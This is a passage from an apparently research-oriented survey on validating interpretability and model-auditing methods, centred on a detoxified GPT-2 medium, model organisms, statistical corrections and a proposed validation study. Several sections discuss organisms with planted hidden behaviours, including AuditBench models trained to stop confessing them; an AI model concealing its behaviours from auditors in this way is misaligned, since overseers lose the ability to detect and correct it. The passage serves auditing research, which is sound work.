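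Haklay and colleagues then asked Claude, without giving it any data, about one of the circuits, which GPT-2 small uses to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Claude listed the circuit's attention heads and their roles from memory. To find out how much the systems relied on this memory, the researchers mixed the experimental results with scrambled ones. Accuracy dropped substantially only when the mixture was more than 70% scrambled. The systems therefore used the evidence, but memory may have helped them when the evidence was moderately noisy.

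The published answers were not always reliable either. Earlier researchers had labelled one head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token. In a check on 150 texts, the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time.

An agent inspecting the detoxified GPT-2 might similarly name neuron 770 of layer 19 because it had read Lee and colleagues' paper. An evaluator can prevent this by shuffling the neurons within each layer, moving each neuron together with all its weights. This changes the numbering but not what the model does.

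Haklay and colleagues also propose a test that needs no answer key. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely affect the output. They exchange the weights that determine where each head reads, and separately those that determine what it writes, and compute

dist(h₁, h₂) = ½ (√JSD_read + √JSD_write)

Here JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's next-token probabilities before and after an exchange. A good grouping puts heads in the same group when the distances between them are small. On a scale from −1 to 1, the published grouping for the Mary and John task scored 0.21, the agent's groupings averaged 0.03, and random ones averaged −0.28. The score measures whether the heads in a group belong together, so a coherent group can still have a wrong description.

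### Are the organisms too easy?

Minder, Slocum and colleagues object that narrow fine-tuning leaves unrealistically clear traces, whereas ordinary chat training leaves few or none. In one experiment, they compared narrowly fine-tuned models with the base model from before chat training, so the difference also included all the chat training. Their agent identified the planted facts about as well as it had without that addition. The narrow training had evidently left much stronger traces than the broad training.

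One reply is that some organisms are deliberately harder than real cases. The post *three types of model organism* puts AuditBench in this group and argues that a method that works on a worst case should also work on a model that hides less. This argument is good for methods based on conversation but weaker for methods that examine a model's internals, because a model that does not admit to a behavior when asked can still have an obvious trace of it in its activations. Sheshadri and colleagues themselves list narrow fine-tuning as a limitation.

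Other researchers have tried to make the organisms more realistic. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 organisms from two models with about a billion parameters each. They used seven training methods to give the organisms harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that nearly all organisms with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Even so, the success of four methods for inspecting a model's internals varied widely between those organisms, and the ranking of the training methods changed with the quirk, the model and the inspection method.

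The most realistic versions learned their quirk during the model's original DPO stage, from a modified part of the usual preference data. They were often among the hardest to interpret. Models that learned a quirk by imitating another organism's answers were generally even harder to interpret.

Unrealistic training can also make inspection harder, which makes a method look worse than it is. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* warns that planting a behaviour may damage the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, therefore check that an organism keeps the original model's abilities and that its outputs and activations look natural. They re-examined 19 of the Lottery organisms and found that the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more general knowledge (correlation 0.76).

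Wang, Bau and Wallace recommend DPO over supervised fine-tuning, followed by averaging the weights with the original model's:

W = (1 − q) W_original + q W_trained

With q at 0.5, for example, every weight moves only half as far from its original value.

These replies make organisms more useful for comparing methods, provided the comparison covers several kinds of training. Even so, a method's success rate on organisms is not an estimate of its success rate on ordinary fine-tuned models.

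### Organisms that resemble a detoxified model

The models that learned a quirk during DPO are probably the closest match to a detoxified model, since detoxification also uses preference pairs. But these models gained a new behavior that one sentence can describe, while detoxification mostly stops an existing behavior through small changes in many neurons.

AuditBench is another partial match. Its models readily confessed to their planted behaviours until further training suppressed the confessions. Comparing the models before and after that training would have a known answer, which is that they stopped confessing. Nobody has scored this comparison, because the benchmark tests only for the behaviour planted earlier.

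Researchers know how a real detoxified model's behaviour changed but disagree about what caused the change. In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Barez suggests judging explanations by whether they help experts catch errors and whether fixes based on them work. This standard is sensible when the correct explanation is unknown, but a wrong explanation can still meet it, because subtracting a toxic direction lowers toxicity whether or not DPO acted on that direction.

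### Testing thousands of neurons at once

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found regions of its brain that seemed to respond. They had tested many regions and deliberately did not correct for the number of tests, to show that this can produce false positives. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns of similar false discoveries in neural networks.

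Suppose an inspector tests each of GPT-2 medium's 98,304 neurons for a change at the 5% level. If nothing had changed, the test would still flag about 0.05 × 98,304 ≈ 4,915 neurons. If 1,000 neurons had really changed and the test detected them all, it would also flag about 4,865 of the 97,304 unchanged neurons, so about 83% of the flagged neurons would be false positives.

The Bonferroni correction keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5% by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 5 × 10⁻⁷. But a neuron's change must then be about five standard errors from zero instead of two, so the test will miss many small changes, and most of DPO's changes are small. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict because it limits only the expected share of false positives on the list.

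Neither correction solves a more basic problem. DPO adjusts all the weights a little, so with enough text an inspector could show that nearly every neuron has changed. A more useful question is whether a neuron changed more than it would have after harmless fine-tuning. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends comparing a result with the results of the same analysis on B control models:

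p = (1 + number of controls with T ≥ T_observed) / (B + 1)

T can be any measure of the effect. The paper's controls are mostly randomised networks, but for this question they should be copies of GPT-2 with harmless fine-tuning. With B copies, the smallest possible p is 1/(B + 1), so reaching the Bonferroni threshold separately for each neuron would take almost two million copies.

The inspector can avoid this by defining T as the largest change in any neuron of a model. If a neuron in the detoxified model changed more than every neuron in 19 control models, then p = 1/20 = 0.05. This p-value already accounts for the number of neurons. In case no single neuron stands out, the inspector should also test the total change in each of the 24 layers. With only 24 tests, the Bonferroni threshold is about 0.002.

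Controls can also change how we interpret a probe's results. In one of the paper's experiments, probes used the activations of BERT, an older language model, to predict whether film reviews were positive. Probes on every layer beat random guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT. The 94% accuracy of Lee and colleagues' toxicity probe needs the same comparison, because individual words can reveal a lot about whether a comment is toxic.

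Even a significant result may have several explanations. In GPT-2, for instance, at least two different sets of neuron changes can reproduce the effect of DPO. When the evidence cannot distinguish between explanations, the paper recommends reporting all of them.

### Standards for explaining a change

In *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (February 2026), Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues proposed ten requirements for explaining why a model's behaviour shifted. They want developers to use them for the records that laws such as the EU AI Act require after substantial changes to a model. The right-hand column applies each requirement to detoxification.

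| Requirement | For a detoxified model |
|---|---|
| Aligned measurement | use the same prompts and measures for both models |
| Localisation | name the layers, heads or neurons involved |
| Contrastive relevance | show that the internal change goes with the fall in toxicity |
| Robustness | repeat with paraphrased prompts and other training seeds |
| Specificity | show that harmless fine-tuning doesn't cause the same change |
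| Causal verifiability | test the explanation by patching or steering |
| Operability | identify something a developer can adjust with few side effects |
| Onset localisation | use intermediate checkpoints to find when the change began |
| Traceability | link every claim to its data, prompts and settings |
| Clarity and calibrated claims | separate correlations from results of interventions |

Ciaperoni and colleagues demonstrated their approach on several models they had fine-tuned on bad medical advice, mainly a small Qwen model. On 93 prompts about emergencies, the original Qwen recommended urgent care 29% of the time. After fine-tuning, the rate was 8.6 to 29.0 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval). They also trained a placebo model on correct medical advice. Its rate did not change significantly, but the interval ran from −4.3 to +18.3 points, so a sizeable change is possible.

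They then replaced the fine-tuned model's activations at the third-to-last layer with the original model's, which raised the rate by 11.8 points. The same patch at an early layer had no significant effect. This is weaker evidence about where the change arose than it seems, because only two layers remain after the late patch, so the output should move towards the original's whichever earlier layer caused the change.

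Another result shows why an inspector needs both the original and the fine-tuned model. Of the 20 SAE features that changed most, eight had become less active, and none of those eight was among the fine-tuned model's 20 most active features. Someone who examined only the most active features would have missed all eight that training had suppressed. In a detoxified model, suppressed features could account for most of the change.

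### A validation study for detoxification

GPT-2 medium is small enough to fine-tune many times, so a study could include models with known answers alongside the detoxified ones. The numbers below are a suggestion.

| Models | Number | Correct answer | What they measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxified, with different seeds | 5 | less toxic, for disputed internal reasons | whether findings repeat and predictions hold |
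| Neutral fine-tunes for reference | 19 | no detoxification | how much harmless training changes neurons |
| Neutral fine-tunes as decoys | 20 | no detoxification | false alarms |
| Detoxified, with a planted habit | 20 | for example, mentioning rivers in texts about cities | missed behaviours |
| Detoxified, with 50 neurons altered | 20 | the list of those neurons | missed components |
| Detoxified, with a diffuse alteration | 20 | no short list of neurons explains it | false claims about location |

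Training the neutral models, for example on formality, should use the same number of preference pairs as training the detoxified models. The neutral models' predictions should also differ from the original model's by about as much as the detoxified models' predictions do. Otherwise, the comparison might only reflect that one group had more training.

The last two rows of the table describe alterations that need no further training. While a detoxified model runs, the evaluator either halves the activations of 50 chosen neurons or shifts those of more than half of all neurons by 1% each, so that the model writes less about a topic such as sport. The weights stay the same, so comparing them will not reveal the alteration. The second alteration imitates the widely spread change that DPO seems to make, so an inspector who attributes it to ten neurons is wrong. Before using any planted model, the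 evaluator should confirm that the model's behaviour changed.

The study would then have five steps:

1. Hide the answers. The evaluator gives the models code names and shuffles their neurons. Some inspectors receive the full pipeline and others only the models' outputs, with the same time and computing budget.
2. Split the prompts. Inspectors develop their explanations on 600 of the 1,199 prompts that provoke abuse. The evaluator keeps the other 599 for the final test, along with new prompts that invite polite insults.
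3. Write down predictions. Before any patching on the held-out prompts, each inspector states the expected result in numbers. For example, patching the shortlist should lower the original model's toxicity from 0.545 to between 0.44 and 0.48, while patching an equally active control group should leave it above 0.53. Without such a statement, an inspector could call almost any drop a success.
4. Intervene. The evaluator runs the patches and checks the predictions, including any for text quality.
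5. Count the errors. The evaluator reports false alarms on the decoys separately from misses on the planted changes, and compares the shortlists for the five detoxified models. Two random lists of 100 neurons would share only about 0.1 neurons on average, so even a modest overlap would be informative.

Twenty models of each kind give only a rough estimate of the miss rate. If an inspector misses 4 of 20 planted habits, the measured rate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6% to 44%. Even with no misses, the true rate could be as high as 14%.

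The real detoxification has no known answer to check against, so the evaluator has to measure the share of the drop in toxicity that patching the shortlist fails to reproduce on the held-out prompts. This share is what the explanation leaves out. A share near zero would be good evidence for the explanation only if the patch also left harmless text intact.

The evaluator should also repeat the planted changes at half and quarter strength, using Wang, Bau and Wallace's weight averaging for the habits and smaller shifts for the altered neurons. An inspector might find 18 of 20 planted habits at full strength but only 5 of 20 at quarter strength. If the same inspector then finds no side effects in a detoxified model, that model is unlikely to have a strong new habit but could easily have a weak one.
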